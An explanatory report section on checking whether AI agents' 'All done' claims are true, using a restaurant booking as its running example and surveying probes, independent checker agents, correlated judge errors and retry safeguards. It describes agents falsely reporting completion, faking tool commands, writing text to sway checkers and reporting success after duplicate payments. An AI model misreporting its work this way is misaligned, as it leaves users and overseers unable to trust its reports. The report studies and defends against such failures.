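*MCAIR*, the system by Xu and colleagues, uses numbers from inside the agent's language model instead of the text the agent wrote. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. At every step of the run, *MCAIR* copies the numbers from one layer just before the model writes its next output. It combines those from the first step, the two or three steps before the final report, and the final step. A simple statistical formula, called a probe, turns them into a probability that the report will be false.

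The researchers trained and tested probes on 3,210 labelled runs by three small models, of which 940 ended in false reports.

| Agent's model | AUROC of *MCAIR* | AUROC of the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.934 | 0.838 |

Some of this signal may come from the task rather than the report. All the false reports came from impossible tasks, while the successes came from possible tasks that the researchers had added separately, so a probe could gain accuracy by distinguishing the two kinds of task. Removing the numbers from the first step, before the agent had done anything, lowered the score for Qwen3-14B from 0.923 to 0.871, which fits this explanation. But the kind of task can't explain all of the signal, because the probe also had to separate false reports from honest failures on the impossible tasks.

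These checkers also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Xu and colleagues left web searches out of the training, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.498 on them, no better than chance. Adding four labelled examples for each combination of prompt and result raised the score to 0.842.

The probe can also work during the run. When the risk goes above 50%, *MCAIR* tells the agent to review its evidence and correct any unsupported claim. This reduced false reports from 73.6% to 16.4% of runs for Qwen3-8B with a neutral prompt, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. These tests used only impossible tasks, so they don't show how often the warning would make an agent abandon a possible errand or withdraw a true claim.

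The main practical obstacle is getting access to the model's internal numbers. This requires running the model from its weights, the values it learned in training, or having its provider supply the numbers. A user whose assistant runs on a closed model can't do this, though the company that runs the model could. Each model also needs its own probe.

### Who writes the record

If the agent writes the log, a judge that reads "checked the website, booking confirmed" has only seen the agent's claim again. The software that connects the model to its tools should therefore write the record. It can save each command and reply as it occurs, along with timestamped screenshots, somewhere the agent can't edit. This risk is real, since METR has found faked tool commands. The Universal Verifier also depends on a record the agent can't edit, because comparing the agent's account with the screenshots is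 pointless if the agent could have altered both.

The agent's reasoning can stay in the record as long as the checker treats it as asserted evidence. *trajectory-judge* cites research in which monitors that read an agent's reasoning could far outperform monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. For example, if the agent wrote "I'll assume this worked" after a step, the checker can look for evidence that the step worked.

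In the system that produced Fara-7B's training examples, one model operates the browser and a second compares screenshots from before and after each action to check whether it had the intended effect. If the first model reports that it has finished but the second classifies the task as incomplete, the second can make it continue. On the dinner errand, this check could detect that clicking "Book" had only reloaded the page, while there was still time to try again.

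### Errors that the agent and checker share

A checker built on the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, may misread the same pages. Suppose an agent fails 100 errands, and in 20 of them it mistook "request received" for a confirmation. A checker with an 8% false-accept rate would pass about 8 of the 100 if its mistakes were independent of the agent's. If it misread those 20 pages in the same way, it would pass all 20 and about 6 of the other 80, for a total of about 26.

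None of these studies measures how large this effect is. Rosset and colleagues used their verifier, running on GPT-5.2, to judge runs by GPT-5 as well as Fara-7B. But people didn't label the GPT-5 runs, so the results can't show whether the verifier was too lenient toward a model from its own family. The closest evidence is the rubric problem, where a model that wrote and scored its own criteria adjusted them to suit the agent. That shows how seeing the agent's work can bias a checker from any model family.

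Combining different kinds of checker can help. The scores of Advani's word-counting program and best judge were only moderately correlated, and each caught some false claims that the other missed. Combining them raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, a small gain, though the added checker was much weaker. For the dinner errand, pairing a language model with a fixed rule that compares the date on the page with 11 December would work better than pairing it with a second language model, which might also accept "Friday" as correct.

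A checker model from a different family than the agent's still has only the record to work from. If the agent never opened the restaurant's "my bookings" page, a person or another program has to open it to confirm the booking.

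## Checker models that gather their own evidence

A checker model with its own tools can open the "my bookings" page itself instead of relying on the agent's record. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge limited to the text it receives can lack evidence in two ways. The text may not show the state of an outside system, such as whether Luca's has the reservation. The judge may also lack a background fact, such as whether the booking service treats "request received" as binding. A checker with a browser could also look for that rule on the service's help pages.

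### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

VeriCUA, the checking system by Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, starts work after the agent has stopped.

1. **Inspect the context.** The checker finds out which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.
2. **Write the requirements.** A model turns the request into a list of single facts that should now be true. It marks each one as hard, meaning that success depends on it, or soft, meaning that it is an extra check.
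3. **Choose the checks.** For each hard requirement, the checker plans two checks that look in different places, if it can. A check can read the screen or use code to read a file, a database or a setting.
4. **Record the findings.** Each finding has to cite a check that really ran. If it doesn't, the software rejects it.
5. **Mark each requirement.** "Met" takes one piece of attested evidence from stored data. "Unmet" takes two separate checks that both contradict the requirement. Anything else is "unknown".
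6. **Give a verdict.** The checker accepts the run if every hard requirement is met and rejects it if any is unmet. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it answers "cannot tell".

Fixed rules, not a model, produce the last two steps, which is sensible because models are poor at recognising when to abstain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they had too little information. In VeriCUA, a model still interprets what each check returns, but it can't accept a run while a hard requirement is unknown.

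The instructions for writing requirements also warn against inventing them. For example, if the user asked for a photo, a new photo in any of the usual folders is enough, even if the checker expected it in a particular one.

### The dinner errand by hand

Suppose the agent has written "All done" about the dinner at Luca's. The checker can read the user's mailbox, bank transactions and bookings page, and has copies of the relevant records from before the run. It finds that Luca's takes bookings through an online service that confirms them by email.

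| Requirement | Checks | What they return | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca's holds a table for four on Friday 11 December at 7 pm (hard) | Open the bookings page, and search the inbox for a confirmation | The page lists the right table as "awaiting confirmation", and there is no email | Unknown |
| The user made one new payment to Luca's, of at most £20 (hard) | Compare the bank transactions with the earlier copy | One new payment of £15.00 | Met |
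| The agent emailed the right details to Sam, Priya and Leo (hard) | Read the new messages in the sent-mail folder | One correct message, addressed to all three | Met |
| The email includes the restaurant's address (soft) | Read the text, and open the attachment | Neither contains the address | Unmet |

The checker abstains because one hard requirement is unknown. The missing address doesn't affect the verdict. The missing confirmation email doesn't prove that the booking failed, since VeriCUA treats a search that finds nothing as weak evidence. If Luca's accepts the booking an hour later and the email arrives, a second check can accept the run. If the page and the email both give 18 December, two checks contradict the requirement, so the checker rejects the run.

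VeriCUA treats whatever is on a screen as temporary, so a screenshot can support a finding but can't confirm a requirement alone. But the bookings page shows a record stored on the restaurant's side, and there may be no better evidence. A household version of VeriCUA would have to accept a freshly loaded page as stored evidence, or it would abstain on every booking that didn't produce an email.

Sources can also conflict. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs, relies on stored data over the conversation whenever that data can show whether a requirement was met. In one test, an agent was supposed to log that it had verified a customer's identity. The researchers deleted the logging step from a successful run but left the conversation. The checking program found no new entry in the verification history and failed the run, as the official grader did. By the same rule, if the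 bookings page lists no table, a checker shouldn't accept the agent's claim that it booked one, even if the agent describes a friendly phone call.

### Results on phones and computers

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). Each test has its own program that decides whether a run succeeded. The table shows each checker's false-accept rate and how often VeriCUA reached a verdict.

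| Test | Single-pass judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The single-pass judge was a weak baseline because it saw only the request and the final screenshot, and answered in one word. The generated script is a more useful comparison, because a model wrote it for each task and it had full access to the device. It still marked 17% to 26% of failures as successes. Sun and colleagues explain that a script written without first inspecting the apps can look for the data in the wrong place.

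All three checkers and the agents used Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA achieved its rates despite sharing a model with the agent it was checking, but the study doesn't show whether a different model would have done better.

Access to stored data seems to matter a lot. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of runs when it could only read the screen and 82% when it could also use code. It made three false accepts in each case. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or on data that an app had stored.

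VeriCUA can also work from recordings alone, but then it has less of an advantage. On 1,019 recordings labelled by people, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. That call used a different prompt from the judge in the table. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4%, the single call scored 57.0%, and a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%.

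### What abstaining does to the figures

Sun and colleagues count every abstention as a verdict of failure. Readers can use the published rates to separate abstentions from actual failure verdicts, and the OSWorld figures for failed runs are accurate to within about one run.

| Test | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Successes undecided | Failures accepted | Failures rejected | Failures undecided |
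|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 29 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 29 | 9 |
| OSWorld | 114 | 4 | 42 | 28 | 136 | 37 |
| ScienceBoard | 24 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 85 | 37 |

On AndroidWorld, three false accepts in 41 failures is 7.3%, so the 7.7% in the main results may come from a slightly different set of runs. The single-pass judge made about six false accepts on the same failures, a difference of only three runs. The other two tests provide much stronger evidence.

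Counting abstentions as failures lowers the false-accept rate, because every failed run that VeriCUA leaves undecided counts as a correct rejection. Among the failed runs it did decide, the rates are about 9% on AndroidWorld, 17% on OSWorld and 8% on ScienceBoard. A checker that always abstained would have a false-accept rate of zero, so the rate means little without the number of successes the checker accepts. VeriCUA accepted as many successes overall as the single-pass judge, with six more on AndroidWorld, six fewer on OSWorld and the same number on ScienceBoard.

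"Failed" and "cannot tell" call for different responses from the user. At least 96% of VeriCUA's rejections were correct in each test, but more than half of the OSWorld runs it left undecided had succeeded. A user who treated "cannot tell" as "failed" and booked elsewhere could easily end up with two bookings. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* argues that when a checker hands an undecided case to someone else, the evaluation should measure the result of the whole system. On the dinner errand, that system includes the user who rings the restaurant.

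VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports across the three tests. If abstentions count as rejections here too, some of those rejections are cases where the checker reached no verdict.

In one such case, the agent was asked for one video but recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. The single-pass judge and the generated script both passed the run. VeriCUA had a copy of the phone's storage from before the run, so it could detect three new clips in the media store, Android's index of photos and videos. However, the researchers' instructions for writing requirements use "take one video" as their example of an exact number, so this case is a poor test of whether the checker would catch a mistake its developers hadn't anticipated.

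### Checking the checker's own claims

A checker that can open every account may still misreport what it finds there. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, describes a checker called Sauron that guards against this. One model examines the end state and the agent's record and proposes claims about them. If a claim is exact, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", a program compares it with the stored value. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks it, given only the claim and the passage cited for it, without the first model's reasoning.

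The researchers tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8, with requests such as "audit my subscriptions". People had judged the runs against 2,586 requirements and found about 30% unmet. The researchers scored each checker by F1, which combines the share of unmet requirements it finds with the share of its objections that are right. A perfect score is 1. Sauron scored 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A checker called Gandalf, which could inspect the end state but not the record, scored 0.92, and a judge that saw only the assistant's final response scored 0.65.

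In another test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs. For one kind, they deleted a saved value from the end state but left the tool's reply that mentioned it, so the tool appeared to have reported a save that never happened. Sauron caught all 49 of these faults without a false alarm. Gandalf had both the full record and the end state, but it flagged the untouched runs slightly more often than the faulty ones, apparently because it didn't properly compare the record with the end state.

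If Sauron runs out of time or searches, it marks the requirement as unmet instead of abstaining, and adds a note that evidence is missing. This is cautious for grading, but an assistant that used Sauron would have to show the user the note. Otherwise, a booking that couldn't be checked would look like one that had failed.

### When the checker misreads the evidence

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that only read records with judges that could also use tools to inspect the end state or search the web. On 516 recorded runs and answers, tools raised the average F1 score for recognising successes from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

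For completion claims, the false-accept rates are more informative, and they improved less consistently.

| Kind of task | GPT-5-mini, record only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 33% | 19% |
| Word documents | 39% | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| Slides | 14% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Files and folders | 42% | 38% | 50% | 49% |
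| Databases | 46% | 35% | 70% | 57% |

On file tasks, DeepSeek passed about half of the failed runs with or without tools. Its score rose with tools because it rejected 9% of the successful runs instead of 30%. These models are fairly old and some of the sets are small (only 24 runs involved Word documents), so the exact rates aren't a reliable guide to current checkers.

As the judge, DeepSeek usually opened the relevant files. Most of its mistakes came from misreading what the tools returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. DeepSeek found those copies and worked out the correct rule, but still called the agent's interpretation "defensible". A lenient checker could similarly excuse a table booked for 7.30 when the user had asked for a different time.

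In both studies, access to the end state helped, and most of the remaining errors were in interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with the human labels, and all but three were about how to read the requirement. Unlike the lenient judge, Sauron mostly erred by being too strict. For example, it rejected "next billing May 22" because the requirement included the year. People had written Sauron's requirements and checked them for ambiguity, whereas a household checker would have to write its own, as VeriCUA does.

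A checker also works better when it knows where to look. *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another checker, also called VeriCUA. In one example, it had to check whether a setting in a presentation program was off. The model operating the program found the setting in two steps when the instructions named the right menu, but without the menu's name it took nine steps and never found it. Across three tests, checkers using models that were not trained for this work, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, agreed with the official results 68–70% of the time. A small model trained for the work reached 74%. A company that checks thousands of bookings could similarly learn where each booking service displays its confirmations.

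### Errors in the official results

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are errors in the results used to grade them. VeriCUA was counted as falsely accepting 28 OSWorld runs, but Sun and colleagues report that the official program had wrongly failed about 18 of them. Without those runs, VeriCUA's false-accept rate would be about 5.5% instead of 13.9%. The single-pass judge's rate would probably fall too, so the correction doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them.

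In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) report similar errors. They examined 150 runs graded as failures across five tests and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (17.5% for OSWorld). Some graders had rejected valid solutions, and some tasks were impossible, such as displaying the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. The researchers didn't examine runs graded as successes, so the audit can't show how many failures the graders missed.

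Websites also change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks. A household checker that reused last month's instructions for reading a booking page could fail in the same way, so it should abstain if the page no longer looks as expected.

### From a test phone to a home

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had root access, so it could read everything stored on the phone, including all the data the official grading program used. The researchers also froze the phone at the end of each run so they could repeat a check on the same state.

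A household checker can gather much less evidence. It has to log in to the restaurant's website like any other customer. The site may text a security code to the user, or block the checker for loading too many pages. Companies that block assistants will probably block their checkers too. The checker can't query the restaurant's database, so the screen-only experiment is probably the better guide to how well it can check the booking itself. If that experiment's result holds for household checkers, they may make few extra false accepts but answer "cannot tell" much more often.

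*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design that could suit home use because it needs only what appears on screen. A separate checker takes fresh screenshots and doesn't see the agent's reasoning. It looks for visible evidence that the requested change happened during the run, so an old reservation doesn't count as a new one. It also checks that other details listed by the developer or user haven't changed.

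### Looking without changing anything

A checker that can change accounts could cause the kind of problem it is looking for. Sun and colleagues limit VeriCUA to a fixed list of 17 commands for reading. Their software blocks attempts to hide other commands inside these, and compares fingerprints of the relevant data taken before and after the check. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because even reading it disturbs the screen. Wang and colleagues rely only on instructing their model to inspect and not repair, and they acknowledge that its actions alter the state it is checking.

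On real accounts, opening an email can mark it as read, and some links cancel a booking as soon as somebody opens them. Limiting the checker's permissions is therefore safer than telling it to be careful. Restaurant websites generally don't offer the read-only access that many mail and calendar services do, so the software running the checker should block it from submitting any form except the login.

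### Privacy and running costs

Like the assistant, the checker reads the user's private accounts. To save money, Sauron limits each search to 20 matches and each reply to 24,000 characters. This reduces how much the checker reads, but it can always search again, so it can still reach any part of the mailbox. Restricting the checker to new messages, as with the snapshots, would protect the user better. Sauron also saves the evidence for each verdict, which is useful in a dispute but creates another copy of private information to protect and eventually delete.

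Reading more text also gives the checker more chances to be misled. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text the agent wrote to influence the checker could still affect its judgement. An email from a stranger could presumably do the same.

Using Sauron to check the 100 assistant runs cost about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 cents per run with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. With Luna, Sauron wrongly passed 63 of the roughly 780 unmet requirements, compared with 21 with Sol. The runs had 26 requirements on average, so an errand with fewer, such as a dinner booking, should cost less to check.

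VeriCUA took 97 seconds for a typical phone task, and the generated script took 60. Sun and colleagues consider their method better suited to selecting training data than to interactive use, but a user who has gone out can wait a minute and a half. Waiting for other people takes longer, and if Luca's doesn't answer until the next morning, the checker has to log in again and run a second check.

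## Choosing and combining checks for a given errand

Checking every errand as thoroughly as possible would take more money and attention, and sacrifice more privacy, than many errands are worth. An unsent birthday greeting matters much less than rent paid into a stranger's account, even if the agent reports "All done" for both.

### Three questions

The answers to three questions are usually enough to choose a check:

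1. What would it cost if nobody noticed that the claim was false?
2. Could the user still put things right once the failure came to light?
3. Which evidence can the user or a checking program reach?

The more harm a failure would do, the more checking is worthwhile. Users can't count on noticing serious failures by themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of ways agents fail, and they thought the failures they considered more severe were also harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people notice, but they fit the case of the airline customer with the missing refund.

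The answer to the second question determines when to check. If a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account, the check has to come before the agent acts. If the risk is that the errand doesn't get done, a check afterwards is fine as long as it leaves time to try again.

The best evidence is the other party's own record, then a receipt that the checker got without going through the agent, then the record of the run. If none of these shows whether the errand was done, somebody has to ask the business.

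A rough calculation can show whether a check is worth running. Suppose 7% of claims about dinner bookings are false, each false claim would cost the user £40 in taxis and a spoilt evening, and a check costing 10p catches 80% of them in time. The check saves 0.07 × 0.8 × £40 = £2.24 per errand on average, though it would save nothing if it ran only after the party had arrived at the restaurant. Suppose it also holds back 12% of the true claims, and the user spends £1 worth of time on a phone call about each. These false alarms cost 0.93 × 0.12 × £1, or about 11p per errand, so the check is clearly worth having. But if the user instead books again and pays a second £15 deposit, the false alarms cost £1.67 per errand and most of the gain disappears.

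### Four errands

| Errand | Before the agent acts | Afterwards | On "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a table for four | Confirm the date, if the deposit is non-refundable | Compare the bookings page or confirmation email with the requested date, within the hour and again the day before | Ring the restaurant before booking anywhere else |
| Email the landlord to give notice | The user reads the text and the address | Look in sent mail at once and for returned mail an hour later, then wait for a reply | Ask the landlord whether the notice arrived |
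| Pay an £84 electricity bill | Compare the payee, account number and amount with the bill | Look at the bank transactions the same day and the supplier's balance a few days later | Don't pay again; ask the bank or the supplier |
| Claim a £60 refund | Check the deadline and the amount | Find the company's acknowledgement the same day, then look for the money after the promised date | Keep the claim open and ask the company, quoting the case number |

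A failed restaurant booking that goes unnoticed spoils an evening, but the user can book elsewhere if they find out while other restaurants still have tables. The first check is therefore more valuable than the second, although only the second can catch a later cancellation. A larger event justifies more effort. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, advises people to confirm bookings directly with venues and to speak to a person before sending money. Konsel-Taylor sells event planning, but the advice is sensible for a wedding.

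The landlord's email is different because a bad message can't be recalled, so the user should approve the text before the agent sends it. A missing message can be sent again, but if the notice has to arrive by 31 December, failing to send it could cost a month's rent. The user should therefore also ask for a written acknowledgement. If the deadline is close and the landlord hasn't answered, the user can resend the email marked as a copy of the first, since a second copy does little harm.

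Paying a bill twice does real harm, so the same response would be wrong for a bill payment. It's better to have the agent pay a week before the due date, so the user can wait for a slow bank entry without risking a late fee. The supplier's balance matters as well as the bank statement, because a payment with the wrong customer number can leave the user's bank account without reducing the bill.

On the first day of a refund claim, the agent can usually show only that the company has received it. The useful safeguard is a reminder in the user's calendar to check for the money, set early enough that they can still take the dispute further if it hasn't arrived.

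### How many false claims still get through

Suppose an assistant reports success on 1,000 errands and 70 of those reports are false, which is the 7% rate estimated from Advani's customer-service data. Suppose also that a checker accepts 87.9% of the true reports, as VeriCUA did on phone tasks. The table shows the result for two estimates of how many false reports the checker accepts.

| | Accepts 7.7% of false reports | Accepts 20% of false reports |
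|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 817 | 817 |
| False reports accepted | 5 | 14 |
| Share of accepted reports that are false | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| True reports held for review | 113 | 113 |
| False reports held for review | 65 | 56 |

Either way, checking greatly reduces the original 7%. The 20% estimate is probably the better guide because it comes from runs where the agent falsely reported completion, and every report in this example claims success. Sun and colleagues calculated the 7.7% from all failed phone runs, including any in which the agent admitted failure.

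The inputs come from different benchmarks, so the table is an illustration and not a forecast for any product. The 87.9% is imprecise because it comes from 33 successful runs. VeriCUA rejected none of those runs outright, so the 113 true reports held for review would mostly be undecided cases.

The agent's reliability matters as much as the checker's. If 26% of the agent's success reports were false, as they might be for an agent that failed half its errands, 3.0% of the reports the same checker accepted would be false on the first estimate and 7.4% on the second. On the second estimate, the user would be about as badly informed as with an unchecked agent 7% of whose success reports were false.

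### Why a second check may add little

If one check lets 14 of the 70 false reports through, how much a second check helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20% of false reports, and the assistant shows "All done" only if both accept. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false reports get through, but if they make the same mistakes, 20% still do.

| How the checks' mistakes are related | False reports that pass both checks |
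|---|---|
| Independent | 70 × 0.2 × 0.2 = about 3 |
| Completely shared | 70 × 0.2 = 14 |

Checks that read the same evidence are probably close to the second row, as when two models both accept "Friday" as the right date.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is:

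k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, whose votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. It also found that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors.

If two errand checkers had errors correlated at 0.39, about 7 of the 70 false reports would pass both. That figure is only a guess, because neither study tested bookings, but a second model may help roughly half as much as it would if the checkers' errors were independent.

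Adding a check that uses different evidence helps more than repeating the same check. In a set of difficult phone tasks, Sun and colleagues found that running the same check three times and combining the results was only modestly better than the best single run. Adding a run that could also inspect screenshots and image files raised the share of tasks with a verdict to 87%. For the dinner, a fixed rule for the date or a call to the restaurant would also add different evidence. The bank statement is different evidence too, but it can't provide a second check on the date because it doesn't contain one.

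Requiring two independent checks to accept a report also holds back more true reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two checks together pass 0.879 × 0.879, or 77%, of the true reports, so the number held rises from 113 to about 211. It therefore makes sense to use the second check only for errands where a false claim would do serious harm. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for fact-checking, in which a panel of models decides most cases but sends risky acceptances to be checked against outside evidence.

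### Retrying without doing it twice

In the example above, a user who treated every held report as a failure and repeated the errand would fix 56 to 65 real failures but create 113 duplicate bookings or payments. Agents can also create duplicates by retrying. When an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the request may have failed, it may still be on its way, or it may have succeeded and only the reply was lost.

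Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a simulation with six services, including billing and email, and disrupted their requests. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always looked for the payment or message before trying again, and they created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs, because they looked, found nothing and tried again before the first request arrived.

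Waiting before checking helps if the user knows how long a request can take. When delays were 90 seconds, waiting two minutes avoided nearly all duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait left duplicates in 16% of runs. Lists of past actions can also lag. In Li's simulation, the sent-mail search took two minutes to show a new message, so an agent that looked there too soon could email the landlord twice.

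The more reliable safeguard is a request identifier, which software engineers call an idempotency key. The agent's software attaches a unique code to the payment request. If it sends the request again with the same code, the service returns the original result instead of charging the card twice. In Li's experiment, offering such identifiers on every service reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the first attempt had no identifier. In two cases the agent made up a new identifier for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

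Li built the disruptions into the test, so these rates don't show how often duplicates happen in normal use. But agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they duplicated something, so an agent's closing message is unlikely to reveal a double payment.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine looking and identifiers in one procedure. After an unclear reply, a read-only check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the software retries only on "false", using the original identifier. They tested it with one small model on two simulated office tasks, where it reduced duplicates without much effect on how many tasks succeeded. For household errands, the procedure could look like this:

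1. Search the other party's system for an existing booking, order or payment, including pending ones.
2. If there is one with the right details, stop.
3. If there is one with the wrong details, change it instead of making another.
4. If there is none, allow for delays and look again.
5. Retry with the original identifier, if the service accepts one.
6. If it doesn't, or if the search can't settle the matter, ask the business first.

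The third step matters for the table booked on 18 December. The agent should ask Luca's to move the booking to 11 December, and shouldn't cancel it until the user has decided what to do if the 11th is full. The company that runs the assistant has to handle the fifth step, because an ordinary user can't attach an identifier to a payment. Many small restaurants won't support these identifiers, so the last step matters most for them.

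### A closing message the user can check

"All done" gives the user nothing specific to check. A better message lists each claim with its evidence and status, and puts anything unfinished at the top. For a partly completed dinner errand, it might contain this table:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leo has the invitation | No message to Leo in sent mail | Not done |
| Luca's received a £15 deposit (limit £20) | Bank shows £15.00 to Luca's, pending | Can't tell yet; next check Thursday |
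| Luca's holds a table for four on Friday 11 December at 7 pm | Email from the restaurant's booking service, Monday 10.42 | Confirmed |
| Sam and Priya have the invitation | Message in sent mail, Monday 10.44 | Sent; no reply yet |

Each row should link to the original evidence, and the date of the dinner should appear in full. The table should also have a row for every part of the request, including the £20 limit, so that an omission shows up as a row marked "not done".

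The software that runs the check should fill in the status, not the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a checklist that marked each requirement of a web search as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the screenshots. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a step the agent wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick.

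Twelve people each reviewed some answers with the checklist and some without. They found errors faster with it. They also judged more answers correctly, 77% compared with 73%, but that difference is too small to mean much in a study of this size. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without. A checklist can therefore make people more confident in wrong answers if its ticks only repeat the agent's claims.

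In an earlier part of the same research, one person had an agent add food to an online basket. The person read and believed the log, which listed three items, but the basket open in the browser held two.

### What people miss when they check

People often check an agent's work without checking the part that is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used an agent to write short computer programs. Some of the programs contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

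Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so carelessness isn't the main explanation. But in 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Only a test that included a refund, or a careful reading of the code, would have revealed the fault. Similarly, "Did you want 11 December?" is a better question to ask about a dinner booking than "Does this look right?"

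Vigilance after a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Programs are also harder to inspect than bookings, so people may well do better when checking a date and a price.

These results suggest that a few specific checks work better than a general resolution to be careful. A user could pick one accepted errand in ten at random and open the original evidence for every claim. Such spot checks are slower to find rare problems. Ten would have a 52% chance of finding at least one false claim if 7% of claims were false, but only a 10% chance if 1% were. They can't replace the checks on expensive errands, but they give the user some idea of how far to trust the assistant.

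### When people take checking back

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using OpenClaw between January and April 2026. In the posts about unreliability, users described runs that ended without doing anything and work that looked finished but that nobody had tested. One wrote that free models "don't always fail loudly". Because these users couldn't tell a finished run from an empty one, they stopped accepting "done" as evidence and went back to checking the work themselves. Most kept the agent but asked less of it.

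How people felt about a check depended heavily on its timing. Users were content to set a rule in advance, such as "nothing sends without a human", or to review the result afterwards. They complained about requests during the run, especially when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved or displayed the question on a machine with no screen. Ma and colleagues judged whether each post described its writer as getting what they cared about. This was the case in 68% of posts about what the agent achieved, but only 29% of posts about the work of supervising it.

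The posts come from early adopters who chose to write about their experiences, and a language model did most of the sorting. The explanation of why people resumed checking is based on the researchers' reading of a small sample, but it is still a good reason to keep questions few and well timed. Olieslagers and colleagues report, for example, that Fo's extra caution meant its simulated user had to answer 0.82 questions per run on the trust tasks, compared with 0.23–0.50 for the models with basic instructions.

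Ma and colleagues suggest letting users write a completion test before the assistant starts. For most people, this would have to be as simple as confirming a short list: Luca's, four people, 11 December at 7 pm, at most £20, three guests. The assistant can then run the checks and return to the user only if something on the list is missing or undecided.

When an errand's outcome takes time to appear, the user or the assistant's software should schedule the next check as soon as the agent sends its closing message, because an undecided claim is easy to forget. For the refund, the user or the software would check the bank account the day after the promised payment date. If the money isn't there, the claim goes back to "not done" and the user still has time to pursue the refund.
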